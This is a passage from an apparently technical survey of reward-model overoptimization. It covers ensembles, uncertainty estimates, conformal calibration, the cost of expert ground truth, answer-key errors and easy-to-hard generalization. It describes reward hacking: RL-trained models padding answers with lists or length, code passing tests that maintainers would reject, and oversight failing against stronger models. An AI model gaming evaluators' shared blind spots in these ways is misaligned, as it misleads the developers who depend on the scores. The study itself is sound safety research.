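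Any λ above 0.11 rejects the off-topic answer here, but the right value depends on the scale of the scores, as it does for a KL penalty. Multiplying every score by ten multiplies the variances by a hundred, so the same λ penalizes disagreement ten times as heavily relative to the mean. Training on comparisons also determines only the differences between the scores of answers to the same prompt. Each model can add its own constant to all of those scores, which makes the models seem to disagree even if they rank the answers identically. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) prevents this by training each model to keep the sum of the two scores in a pair close to zero.

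### Early tests of ensembles

Coste and colleagues repeated the experiment by Gao, Schulman and Hilton with open models. Their gold evaluator was a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on human preferences. It labelled the comparisons used to train ensembles of five proxies, which had 44 million parameters each in the main runs. In some runs, the researchers flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between people.

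With best-of-n at up to 12,500 samples, the ensembles' final gold scores were up to about 30% higher than a single proxy's average when labels were clean, and up to about 75% higher when they were noisy. Overoptimization did not occur with the minimum or the variance penalty, but it did with the mean when labels were noisy. Under reinforcement learning, the minimum and the variance penalty reduced overoptimization without eliminating it. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 eliminated it without noticeably reducing quality. A single proxy needed a coefficient of 0.2, which lowered the final score considerably.

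Eisenstein and colleagues used human preference data and reached a less favourable conclusion. They repeated pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text, with five random seeds at each of three model sizes. They then fine-tuned each pretrained model five times, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. All 25 had similar accuracy on comparisons like the training data. But on two of the three tasks, when reward models from different pretraining runs picked the best of 16 answers, they made different choices more than half the time.

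On a summarization task, best-of-n with a single 3-billion-parameter reward model beat the reference policy on 85.3% of prompts, as judged by a larger reward model. Using an ensemble of five reward models raised this to 87.3% when they shared the same pretraining and to 90% when their pretraining differed.

Even in the ensembles with different pretraining, the members shared errors. After reinforcement learning against one of these ensembles, about half of a chat assistant's answers contained lists, compared with about 8% of the answers in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length on one task. On another, which rewarded factual consistency, they became shorter and left out numbers. The members all rewarded these changes, so measuring their disagreement did not reveal the errors. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good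 and bad answers but underestimate it far from the data, where all the members may extrapolate in the same way.

The choice of gold evaluator may explain part of the difference between the two studies. Coste and colleagues measured quality with the same model that had labelled the training data. If that model overrated long answers and the proxies learned to do the same, the error would have looked like good judgement. Eisenstein and colleagues found a sign of this problem. PaLM 2, a language model that had not seen the preference data, detected more overoptimization than the larger reward model trained on that data.

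In an earlier paper, *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) measured how well disagreement among ensemble members tracks error on individual comparisons. They trained one reward model on a full set of human comparisons of summaries and treated its predictions as the truth. They then trained ensembles on part of the data, with labels drawn from those predictions. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was about 0.25 with three members and at most 0.36 with 42, so disagreement explained no more than about 13% of the variation in error. Using disagreement to choose which human comparisons to label was no better than choosing at random. Gleave and Irving suspected that the members were too similar because they all started from one pretrained model.

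### When averaging helps

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, relate the value of an ensemble to the correlation between its members' errors. Suppose J evaluators have errors with the same variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ. If they don't also differ by a constant for each prompt, then

error variance of the mean = σ² · [1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J]

expected disagreement = σ² · (1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J

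Disagreement here is the variance among the J scores. It measures only the error that averaging removes, which is the part on which evaluators differ. The error they share remains after averaging. Disagreement and the error variance that remains add up to σ². The table shows the result for five evaluators with σ² = 1.

| Error correlation ρ | Error variance of the mean | Expected disagreement | Limit on over-rating of the best of 100 |
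|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1.36 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 2.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 2.91 |

For a given σ², disagreement is lowest when the mean is least reliable. With ρ = 0.5, adding evaluators without limit would reduce the error variance only from 0.60 to 0.50. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about training with a KL penalty. As a "good" ensemble grows to n members, the gold reward approaches its optimum at a rate of 1/√n, but correlated errors limit how much of that reward the ensemble can recover.

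The last column comes from a guarantee for searches over a limited number of candidates. If the mean's error has variance v and tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, the winner among K candidates is over-rated by at most √(2v log K) on average, not counting any error shared by every answer to the prompt. On average, the winner's true quality falls short of the best candidate's by at most twice this amount.

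The guarantee about true quality is useful only if the evaluators are fairly accurate. If true quality follows a normal distribution with standard deviation s, the best of K candidates is about s√(2 log K) above average when K is large. The guarantee then ensures that the winner beats a random answer only if √v is less than half of s. With five evaluators and ρ = 0.5, s must exceed 1.5 times the standard deviation of a single evaluator's error.

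Developers can't estimate v from the evaluators' scores alone. Adding any feature of the answers, such as length, to true quality and subtracting it from every evaluator's error leaves all the scores unchanged, so they can't show whether length is a real merit or a shared mistake. Moya and colleagues proved the same kind of limit for training records. If developers instead measure errors against a gold evaluator, noise in the gold scores looks exactly like an error that all the evaluators share.

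Afrin and Shihab tried to certify a limit on v for school math problems, using 80 pairs of answers. The typical estimate of v was 0.017, but the allowance for sampling error was about 0.61, so the certified limit was no tighter than the range of possible scores. The allowance shrinks with the square root of the number of pairs. They calculate a useful guarantee would take about 100,000 pairs, which means checking 200,000 answers.

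They also had five reward models choose among 32 answers to each of 120 math problems. About 37% of the problems had at least one correct answer. Selecting by the mean score yielded a correct answer for 10.0% of the problems, while selecting by the minimum score and selecting with a penalty for uncertainty each yielded one for 10.8%, a difference of one problem. The full ensemble beat the average single reward model by 2.8 percentage points. The model that wrote the answers was right only 3% of the time, so the result may not apply to stronger models.

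### Uncertainty from a single model

Running several large reward models during training takes a lot of memory and compute, so researchers have also tried to estimate uncertainty from one model. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Reward Overoptimization via Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, use the embedding, the list of numbers in the model's last layer from which it calculates the score. They combine the embeddings of all the training answers into a matrix M and compare each new embedding e with it:

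M = cI + Σ e·eᵀ

uncertainty = b · √(eᵀ M⁻¹ e)

The sum runs over the training answers, I is the identity matrix, c is a small constant, and b sets the scale. For example, suppose each embedding has two numbers, and b and c are both 1. If 100 training answers have the embedding (1, 0) and one has (0, 1), M has 101 and 2 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. A new answer at (1, 0) has an uncertainty of √(1/101), or 0.10, and one at (0, 1) has √(1/2), or 0.71. An answer at (10, 0) has an uncertainty of 1.0, so the estimate also rises when optimization pushes a familiar feature far beyond its usual range, if the embedding reflects the change.

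This method needs no calibration data beyond the comparisons used to train the reward model, but it cannot detect a bias in those comparisons. If labellers consistently overrated confident answers, the training data would contain many of them, and the model would give them high scores with low uncertainty.

Zhang, Ton and colleagues tested the estimate under reinforcement learning, using a 13-billion-parameter gold model and a 7-billion-parameter proxy and recording outputs every ten steps. The uncertainty rose as the proxy and gold scores moved apart, both for a chat assistant and for summarization. The disagreement among three 7-billion-parameter reward models also rose with the gap. With three 3-billion-parameter models, the correlation was much weaker, and on summarization it was negative, so a developer using them for that task would have tended to apply larger penalties where the proxy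 was more accurate.

They also developed a training method that uses the worst plausible version of the last layer, judged over all outputs together. They prove that this is less pessimistic than penalizing each output separately. In a separate test with human preference data, the resulting summaries beat those from ordinary reinforcement learning on 75% of prompts and lost on 18%. The method relies on good reference answers to keep it from becoming too cautious. It beat a version without them on 74% of prompts and lost on 17%.

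*RewardUQ* (2026) compares four ways of estimating uncertainty. Two are ensembles whose members share most of their parameters. The third repeatedly switches off random parts of one network and measures how much the score varies. The fourth makes the last layer Bayesian and uses an uncertainty formula much like the one above. No method was best in every setting, and the model's size and earlier training mattered most. The comparison used ordinary preference data and deliberately left out reinforcement learning, so it doesn't show which estimates would stay reliable on optimized outputs.

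### Conformal methods

Conformal methods use outputs with known ground truth, called a calibration set, to turn a proxy's past errors into a guarantee about new outputs. A simple version works as follows:

1. For each of m calibration outputs, calculate how far the proxy's score is above the true quality.
2. Choose a permitted failure rate δ. Sort the errors from lowest to highest and take the one in position (m + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up. This is the cut-off.
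3. For a new output from the same source, the proxy's error exceeds the cut-off with probability at most δ.

The guarantee holds because the new output's error is equally likely to have any rank among the m + 1 errors. With 99 calibration outputs and δ = 10%, the cut-off is the 90th smallest error.

Subtracting the same cut-off from every score leaves the ranking unchanged, so best-of-n still picks the same output. To change the selection, the developer can divide each error by an uncertainty estimate before sorting. The cut-off then serves as λ, the number of units of uncertainty to subtract from each score, so λ is based on ground truth instead of a guess.

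Optimization breaks the guarantee if the calibration set contains only ordinary outputs. In the three-output example from the first section, the proxy scores A 0.28 below its true quality, B 0.12 below, and C 0.24 above. With 99 ordinary outputs and δ = 10%, the cut-off is almost certain to be −0.12. The developer would conclude that true quality is at least 0.12 above the proxy score 90% of the time. That bound fails for C, which best-of-n selects 87% of the time at n = 100.

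As in the audits by Ma and Zhao, a failure rate of δ on ordinary outputs can rise to nδ among best-of-n winners. To guarantee a failure rate of at most 10% among winners at n = 100, the developer therefore needs δ = 0.1% and at least 999 calibration outputs. If they calibrate on best-of-100 winners instead, nine are enough to produce a cut-off, though a cut-off based on so few would be very cautious.

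As with audits, developers have to renew the calibration when reinforcement learning changes the model. *C-GRPO* (Fayyazi, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) saves compute on math and science questions by no longer sampling answers once a calibrated test leaves only one plausible answer. To renew the calibration, the method has the current model answer a set of calibration questions again at intervals, and a program compares the results with known answers. The method used 49% to 70% fewer samples in training, with about the same accuracy.

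Recalibration takes little ground truth here because one known answer is enough to check any number of attempts at the same question. For an essay or a research proposal, an expert has to judge each new output, so every recalibration would require new expert verdicts.

#### Reusing data from a safe policy

Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, set a limit on optimization without first testing the optimized model. They start from a policy already known to be safe and record which of its outputs break a rule, such as by making a false claim. They then set a limit, β, on how many times likelier any output may be under the new policy than under the safe one.

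To estimate the new policy's failure rate, the method weights each recorded output by its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated it. The search starts close to the safe policy and raises β only while the estimated failure rate, plus a safety margin, stays within the user's tolerance. Testing every β and choosing the highest that looks safe would be unreliable, because it would favour values whose risk the data happen to underestimate.

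The user states an acceptable failure rate, and the method converts it into a limit on how far the policy may move. A β of 100 keeps the KL divergence below log 100, or 4.6 nats. It also rules out the policies described by Kwa and colleagues that make extreme outputs a billion times more likely while barely increasing the KL divergence.

However, the method depends on the record containing the relevant failures. In the three-output example, 100 recorded outputs would include about two copies of C, and each would get a weight of about 43 in the estimate of best-of-100's failure rate. The data would probably miss very rare errors, as with the correlation used to set a chi-squared penalty. The safety margin should then keep the new policy close to the safe one, which protects against these errors but also limits improvement.

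*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) uses similar weights to retrain the reward model as the policy changes. It gives more weight to comparisons between answers that the current policy is more likely to produce. This improved results on summarization and chat, but reweighting can't provide labels for kinds of answers that nobody has compared.

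### Setting the penalty and checking the estimate

Developers still need ground truth to choose λ. Coste and colleagues chose their settings by comparing final gold scores. Their largest best-of-n test used 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, or 12.5 million in total. Many values of λ worked about equally well, so a rough choice may take far fewer gold scores.

Evidence from recent reinforcement learning experiments is limited. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) reduces rewards where an ensemble disagrees, but tests this in grid worlds and continuous-control tasks rather than on language models. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) used three 1.7-billion-parameter reward models for both the reward and the uncertainty estimate. It found that training a reasoning model more cautiously on fixed data made reward hacking worse when the model later trained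 on its own new outputs. A cautious setting that works at one stage may therefore need rechecking at the next.

Developers also have to check that uncertainty tracks error on the outputs that optimization selects. With the same error rates as in the earlier calculations, it takes about 60 checks to distinguish a correlation of 0.36 from zero, and about 780 for a weaker correlation of 0.1. They have to repeat these checks at each level of optimization pressure.

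A good overall correlation doesn't rule out a shared error, because the evaluators agree on the outputs it affects. Developers should therefore also check a random sample of low-uncertainty winners, since those are the outputs where they plan to trust the proxy. If 59 such checks found no over-rated output, developers could be 95% confident that at most 5% of low-uncertainty winners are over-rated, by the calculation Ma and Zhao use for audits. These winners would go unchecked if every label went to the outputs with the most disagreement.

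## Why ground truth gets scarcer as tasks get harder

The number of ground-truth checks a developer needs depends on the size of the difference they want to detect and on how much scores vary. The earlier example of 1,568 checks per checkpoint applies to both school arithmetic and scientific research if the loss is a tenth of a standard deviation in each. But on harder tasks, each check tends to take longer and be less reliable, and fewer people can do it.

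### Hours per judgement

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) had experienced professionals compare AI and human work, such as legal documents and engineering designs, on tasks from 44 occupations. An expert's first review of a task took 109 minutes on average and cost $86 in median wages. Doing the task took 404 minutes, so checking took about a quarter as long.

Splitting a large judgement into small ones doesn't remove the work. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI agents could reproduce the results of 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. Grading was divided into 8,316 pass-or-fail items, or about 416 per paper. The researchers estimated that an expert familiar with the paper could check each item in under 15 minutes, but grading one complete attempt still took tens of hours.

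The table multiplies these times by 1,568, taking "tens of hours" to mean 20. A working year is 2,080 hours.

| Judgement | Expert time for one | Expert time for 1,568 |
|---|---|---|
| One item from a replication attempt | 15 minutes | 392 hours (10 weeks) |
| One comparison of professional work | 109 minutes | 2,848 hours (1.4 years) |
| One complete replication attempt | 20 hours | 31,360 hours (15 years) |

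These figures are for one checkpoint, and a comparison needs two. The checks in the second row would cost about $135,000 per checkpoint in wages and, if each used a new task, would need more than the 1,320 tasks in the full GDPval set. The third row may overstate how many checks are needed, because a score averaged over hundreds of items varies less than a single verdict, so a given fall is easier to detect. But even the 98 checks needed to detect a loss of almost half the gain would take nearly a year of expert work at 20 hours each.

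AI judges are much cheaper. Starace and colleagues' judge graded an attempt for about $66 and had an F1 score of 0.83 against human grades (1 is perfect). Such a judge is a gold evaluator, so developers still need people to check it for errors, as Starace and colleagues did using hand-graded attempts at five papers.

### Fewer people who can judge

Patwardhan and colleagues required applicants to have at least four years of professional experience and to go through an interview, a background check, training and a quiz. They chose fewer than 10% of them to write tasks for the full set. For PaperBench, one of each paper's original authors helped write its grading rubric, and each rubric took several weeks. Starace and colleagues found it hard to train other people to write rubrics of the same quality.

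In medicine, *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026) shows that AI judges are more readily available than experts. When the paper was published, its AI judges had already graded the answers, running on local hardware at no charge, but physicians had not yet graded the 52 answers set aside for them.

Sometimes nobody on a project has the right expertise. In *Humanity's Last Exam*, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 2,500 very hard academic questions with short answers from nearly 1,000 specialists. When Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) rechecked the set with experts and AI models for *HLE-Verified*, they could not settle whether 689 of the questions were valid, and labelled each of these with the kind of specialist it needs. The number is partly due to caution, because they did not try to repair questions in fields where correctness is hard to establish objectively.

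### Disagreement among experts

HealthBench, the set of medical conversations used earlier to check a training run, also has repeated physician grades. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) analyses 60,896 of these grades from 186 physicians. Usually two physicians applied the same criterion to the same answer, and they disagreed in 22.5% of cases. The disagreement rate ranged from 19.2% for criteria about expressing uncertainty to 30.0% for criteria about seeking missing context.

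In GDPval, experts agreed with each other 71% of the time, and an automated grader agreed with them 66% of the time. Agreement was highest for the weakest models, whose work was easiest to tell apart from a professional's. Expert verdicts can therefore become less reliable as optimization improves the outputs. This makes a validity threshold harder to find, because the developer has to compare the best checkpoints with each other.

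#### Passing tests and acceptable code

Experts can also disagree with decisions that their own projects have already made. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had four maintainers of three open-source projects review proposed code changes without being told who wrote them. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the 47 human-written changes that their projects had merged years before, although on average they rated these changes 90% of the way to acceptable. They may have rejected some because the issues were old and the usual automatic checks were unavailable.

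The maintainers also reviewed 296 changes written by AI models. METR divided the models' acceptance rates by 68% to allow for the maintainers' inconsistency, so a raw rate of 34% became 50%. After this correction, the models' acceptance rate was still 24 percentage points below their pass rate on SWE-bench Verified's tests. About half of the changes that passed would not have been merged. Some had poor style, some broke other code, and some did not fix the problem.

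Estimates of what a model can do also depend on whether success is measured by tests or by maintainers' decisions. Based on the tests, METR estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a 50% chance of success on tasks that take a person about 50 minutes. Based on the maintainers' decisions, its estimate was about 8 minutes. METR had to extrapolate to get both estimates.

METR does not conclude that the models could not write acceptable code. Each had one attempt and no feedback, and better prompting might have fixed many of the problems. The newest model in the study dates from 2025, so the gap may have changed. The correction is also uncertain, because a rate of 68% from 47 changes has a margin of error of about 13 points.

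### Errors in the answer key

An expert's answer key can grade any number of attempts, but someone has to check the key, and checking it gets harder as the questions get harder. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, reviewers of Humanity's Last Exam spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its accuracy in full.

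FutureHouse, a company that builds AI tools for searching scientific literature, audited the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers* reports that the audit found 29% of the answers, with a margin of error of 3.7 points, were directly contradicted by published research. The exam's makers checked a health-focused subset themselves and found a rate of 18%, or 25% under a different rule for counting expert disagreement.

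Zhai and colleagues approved only 668 of the 2,500 questions without changes. They revised another 1,143, but some of these had errors only in the explanation, which doesn't affect grading. Changes in model scores better indicate how many questions had errors that did. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose by about 10 points on the whole text-only set and by 38 points on questions whose wording or answer had changed. Dividing the first gain by the second suggests that these questions made up about 26% of the set, and the same calculation for most of the other models gives nearly the same figure. The gains may be slightly inflated, because the reviewers used AI answers as one source of evidence about which answer keys were wrong.

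The way Phan and colleagues selected questions probably increased the share of questions with wrong answer keys. They rejected questions that leading models could answer, and a model that answers correctly will seem to fail if the key is wrong. If 5% of 1,000 submitted questions have wrong keys and models solve 80% of the rest, the filter keeps all 50 questions with wrong keys and 190 with correct ones, so 21% of the surviving keys are wrong. If the models improve and solve 95%, only about 48 questions with correct keys survive, and more than half of the surviving keys are wrong, even though the question writers were just as careful.

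Benchmarks based on completed work may have fewer errors. Epoch AI estimates that 5% to 10% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified are flawed, and the rate is that low partly because maintainers had already merged a fix for every issue in it. Better models can also help find flaws, as OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out, so the cost of auditing a benchmark may fall even as its questions get harder. But when a model disagrees with the answer key, someone still has to decide which is right.

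### How label errors increase the number of checks

Suppose experts label each output pass or fail, and a fraction e of the labels are flipped at random. If the true pass rate is p, then

measured pass rate = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = e + (1 − 2e)p

The measured difference between two checkpoints therefore shrinks to 1 − 2e times its true size. The number of checks needed to detect a difference grows with the inverse square of its measured size, so the number needed rises by a factor of about 1/(1 − 2e)².

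| Labels flipped, e | Measured share of the true difference | Checks needed instead of 1,568 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% | 1,936 |
| 10% | 80% | 2,450 |
| 20% | 60% | 4,356 |
| 30% | 40% | 9,800 |

The factor of 1.6 is accurate for pass rates near 50%. At a true pass rate of 90%, flipping 10% of the labels also makes the results more variable, so the number of checks rises by a factor of 2.6.

Developers can't observe e directly, but they can estimate it from how often experts disagree. If two experts make independent errors at the same rate, they disagree with probability D = 2e(1 − e). Since (1 − 2e)² = 1 − 2D, the factor is 1/(1 − 2D). The physicians disagreed 22.5% of the time, which implies that about 13% of their labels are wrong and that the developer needs 1.8 times as many checks. GDPval's 71% agreement gives a factor of about 2.4, though this is approximate because its experts could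 also declare a tie. That factor would raise the 2,848 hours in the earlier table to about 6,800, or more than three years of work.

If errors are random and new outputs cost little to generate, a developer who wants an average score should spend extra expert time on new outputs. A second opinion on the same output reduces only the labelling noise, while a new output also reduces the noise from differences between outputs. The developer still needs some second opinions to estimate D. But experts can agree and all be wrong, so the true error rate may be higher than D implies.

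Unlike random flips, errors in an answer key mostly cause correct answers to be marked wrong, because incorrect answers rarely match the wrong key. If 29% of keys are wrong, measured differences shrink to 71% of their true size, and the number of checks needed to detect them roughly doubles. Random flips at the same rate would raise that number more than fivefold. But collecting more answers to the same questions doesn't average out errors in the key, and training on those questions would reward the model for reproducing the mistakes.

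### Outcomes that come late or only once

For some tasks, the best ground truth is what happens when someone uses the result, but that can take a long time to appear. Patwardhan and colleagues measured models' abilities directly because economic growth and adoption are lagging indicators of AI's effects. Earlier technologies such as electricity and computers took years or decades to spread through the economy. If a developer waited that long to compare two checkpoints, both would be obsolete before the results came in.

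One-off outcomes also prevent direct comparisons. If two checkpoints each write a five-year plan for a company, the company can follow only one, so nobody learns how the other would have turned out. The developer therefore can't reduce the number of checks needed by comparing the checkpoints' scores on the same prompts. An expert can judge today which plan looks better, but that judgment is itself a proxy for the outcome.

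### When a machine can check the result

Some very hard tasks are easy to check. In 2026, AI systems produced computer-checked proofs of long-open problems in mathematics. A proof checker verifies every step mechanically, so mathematicians don't have to judge whether a long argument is valid. A developer reconstructing a finished program's source code can compile each attempt and compare the result with the original program.

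When a checker can judge attempts against a formal statement, people do most of the work of establishing ground truth once per problem. After they approve the statement, the checker can judge any number of attempts, from any checkpoint and at any optimization pressure. The expert time needed then depends on the number of problems instead of the number of outputs.

People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches what they meant. In the proof language Lean, for example, 3 − 5 equals 0 if the numbers are declared as natural numbers, so a statement that involves subtraction may be true for an unintended reason. A statement with contradictory assumptions is worse, because anything can be proved from them. Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, note that even with formal tools, someone has to know how the tools behave and whether the inputs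 are well specified.

These mistakes are more common among successful proofs than among formal statements overall, because accidentally easy statements are more likely to be proved. Suppose 5% of formal statements are accidentally easy, and a model can prove all of these but only 10% of the rest. About a third of its proofs will be of statements that nobody intended. For a stronger model that proves 90% of the correct statements, the share would be about 6%. People therefore need to check the statements most carefully when a model succeeds on problems usually beyond it.

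*VeRA* (2026) provides evidence that such mistakes become more common as problems get harder. It generates math problems whose answers a program computes, and experts then audit each question and answer. All 220 fresh problems of ordinary difficulty passed. Of 2,299 candidates made harder, 1,733 passed at first, so about a quarter failed even though a program had computed the answers. Another 454 passed after repairs.

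Comparing programs with an original has a similar weakness if the comparison covers only some inputs. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025), quoted in the discussion of *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers*, found this problem in KernelBench, a benchmark of AI-written programs for graphics chips. The benchmark overestimated correctness by about 31% because its tests did not thoroughly cover edge cases and memory layouts. Code may also behave correctly but be something nobody wants to maintain, as METR found with merge decisions.

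### Evaluation by critique

Marro and colleagues propose a method for tasks that people can no longer judge as a whole and that have no complete mechanical check. It relies on the fact that a specific error can be much easier to verify than a complete answer. Suppose a long proof claims that n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n. A critic can point out that n = 40 gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41, and anyone can confirm this in seconds without reading the proof.

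Their method compares several AI models as follows:

1. One model writes a question and its own answer. The question stays in the test only if that answer survives criticism from every other model and no critic shows that the question is badly posed.
2. Another model answers the question. The model that wrote the question either accepts this answer or identifies a specific error or gap in it.
3. If there is a dispute, the two models debate the criticism. Other models then vote on it, and people decide if the vote is not unanimous.
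4. The answer counts as correct if no criticism succeeds.

Marro and colleagues tested eight models on 352 questions from 44 areas of mathematics, which produced 2,464 answers. Human adjudication took about 90 hours, or roughly two minutes per answer. The models' scores had rank correlations of 0.82 to 0.85 with their results on three mathematics competitions. Replacing the human adjudicators with any of the models, even the much weaker GPT-3.5, left the ranking almost unchanged.

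The method assumes that wrong answers contain errors that someone can demonstrate from a short excerpt. This is often true in mathematics and programming, but a poor business strategy may contain no single false step. The method also assumes that the critics are good enough to find the errors and that the adjudicators don't uphold false criticisms. Even then, Marro and colleagues acknowledge that a stronger critic might later refute an answer that the available critics could not.

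They looked for errors the critics had missed by comparing pairs of unrefuted answers to the same question. Of 3,779 pairs, 160 (4.2%) contradicted each other, so at least one answer in each of those pairs was wrong. The rate was 14% to 18% for pairs involving GPT-3.5 and at most 0.4% between leading models. The low rate between leading models could mean that their answers were nearly always right or that they shared the same errors, and this test can't distinguish the two.

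Finding a validity threshold is also much harder than ranking eight models that range from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2, because the differences between checkpoints are small. The answers that survive criticism include every error the critics miss. If optimization makes errors harder to find, the share of answers that survive can keep rising after true quality has started to fall. To rule this out, developers would need to measure how many errors the critics miss at each checkpoint, which requires answers that someone has verified without relying on the critics.

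## Whether thresholds found on easy tasks hold on hard ones

Because ground truth is scarce on hard tasks, developers may want to find a validity threshold on easy tasks, where checks take less expert time, and apply it to hard ones. Several lines of research suggest that what a model or evaluator learns on easy tasks partly carries over to harder ones, but they don't show that the threshold also carries over.

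### What might carry over

An evaluator's ability to rank answers may carry over from easy tasks to hard ones, so that the answers it scores higher are still usually better. The curve of true quality against optimization pressure may also keep its shape, for example by rising to one peak and then falling. The peak may also stay at the same KL divergence, and a developer can reuse a threshold only if it does.

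The peak of the curve can move on harder tasks even if the evaluator still ranks well and the curve keeps its shape. The best-of-n curve d(α − βd) peaks at d = α/(2β), which is the threshold, where α reflects the early gain and β the harm from the proxy's errors. If harder tasks halve both constants, the gain halves and the threshold stays the same. If they lower α and raise β, the curve is still a parabola but peaks earlier.

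Gao, Schulman and Hilton found nearly the same peak for language models of two sizes, but they did not compare tasks of different difficulty.

### How an average can hide the hard tasks

Suppose easy tasks follow the curve used in earlier sections, d(0.6 − 0.1d), and hard tasks follow d(0.3 − 0.15d). The proxy is useful on both at low pressure. The last column shows the average gain if one prompt in ten is hard.

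| d | KL (nats) | Gain on easy tasks | Gain on hard tasks | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.465 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.720 |
| 2.71 | 7.4 | 0.89 | −0.29 | 0.774 |
| 3 | 9 | 0.90 | −0.45 | 0.765 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.80 | −1.20 | 0.600 |

Gain peaks at 9 nats on easy tasks and at 1 nat on hard ones. A developer who stops at 9 nats on hard tasks gets a gain of −0.45, which is worse than not optimizing.

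Averaging scores across easy and hard tasks hides the problem. The average peaks at 7.4 nats, where hard tasks have already lost 0.29. Using the right limit for each kind of task would raise the average only from 0.774 to 0.825, so the combined score looks good. Even if half the prompts were hard, the average would peak at d = 1.8, where hard tasks keep only about a third of their possible gain.

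### Early evidence that training on easy tasks helps

*Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2024) tested whether evaluators trained on easier math problems could judge harder ones. The study used MATH, a set of competition problems with five difficulty levels, and provided solutions and answers only for levels 1 to 3. Reward models trained on those levels helped choose better answers from the samples on levels 4 and 5. Their advantage over a majority vote was larger on the hard problems than on the easy ones.

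This is good evidence that the ability to rank answers can carry over from easy tasks to hard ones. The results were weaker when the researchers used these reward models in training. The table shows accuracy for a 7-billion-parameter model. PPO is a common reinforcement learning algorithm, and iterative DPO trains in rounds on comparisons between the model's own answers.

| Training | Levels 1–3 | Levels 4–5 | All |
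|---|---|---|---|
| Before optimization | 44.1% | 14.9% | 28.8% |
| PPO on all questions | 53.8% | 16.0% | 34.0% |
| Iterative DPO on easy questions | 53.8% | 16.0% | 34.0% |
| Iterative DPO on all questions | 49.6% | 10.7% | 29.2% |

In the last run, overall accuracy rose slightly while accuracy on hard problems fell by 4.2 percentage points, as in the two-curve example. Correct answers on the hard problems fell from 39 to 28 out of 262, so the drop could be due to chance. But a developer who looked only at overall accuracy would not have known to investigate.

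Sun and colleagues chose when to stop each run by its accuracy on 500 validation problems from all five difficulty levels. This used ground truth for hard problems to set the limit, so they did not test whether a threshold found on easy problems holds on hard ones.

Their programming experiment gives a little evidence about the shape of the curve. They trained a reward model on introductory problems and used it for best-of-n on harder ones. With a 34-billion-parameter model, the share of tests passed on introductory problems rose from 28.5% at n = 1 to 36.3% at n = 4 and 45.9% at n = 16. On competition problems, it rose from 4.4% to 10.5% and then stalled at 10.0%. However, there were only 100 competition problems, the share of them solved completely kept rising, and the share of tests passed didn't stall with a 7-billion-parameter model.

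Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, measured how well easy examples can replace hard ones in training. They tested each model on hard questions after giving it easy examples, hard examples or none, and calculated

gap recovered = (accuracy with easy examples − accuracy with none) / (accuracy with hard examples − accuracy with none)

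If a model scores 50% with no examples, 60% with hard ones and 58% with easy ones, the easy examples provide 80% of the improvement that the hard ones do. On four sets of science, math and general-knowledge questions, this share was usually between 70% and 100%. Easy examples could be the better choice when hard ones took twice as much effort to collect or had twice as many wrong labels.

Models recovered less of the gap when the examples were much easier than the test questions. On college science questions, a model given 8th-grade examples recovered 74%, and one given 3rd-grade examples recovered 57%. Hase and colleagues think a few examples mainly draw out knowledge a model already has. If so, the results show little about proxies, because a reward model's errors on unfamiliar answers come from what its training data left undetermined.

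Burns and colleagues studied a related problem, called weak-to-strong generalization, in 2023. They trained strong models on labels from weaker ones, as an analogy for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. On language tasks, GPT-4 trained with labels from a GPT-2-level model performed almost as well as GPT-3.5. Strong reward models did much worse, usually recovering only about 10% of the performance gap between their weak supervisors and strong models trained on correct labels.

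In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Engels and colleagues studied how oversight changes as the gap in ability between the overseer and the overseen model grows. They had models play games in which one tries to catch or outargue another, and rated the players on the Elo scale used in chess. When the overseen model was 400 points stronger, the overseer succeeded 51.7% of the time in debates but 9% to 14% of the time in the other three games. Oversight that works on one task may therefore fail on another with the same gap in ability.

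### Later tests across difficulty levels

Later work found less generalization between easy and hard tasks. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, estimated difficulty from the results of thousands of language models on six sets of questions. They used a formula from educational testing:

probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

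The researchers divided each set into ten levels of difficulty, trained models on one level at a time and tested them on the other nine. Training helped less as the gap in difficulty between the training and test levels grew, and sometimes a model did worse than it had with no training. On one set of multiple-choice questions, training on the easiest level helped at nearby levels but quickly lost its effect in the harder half.

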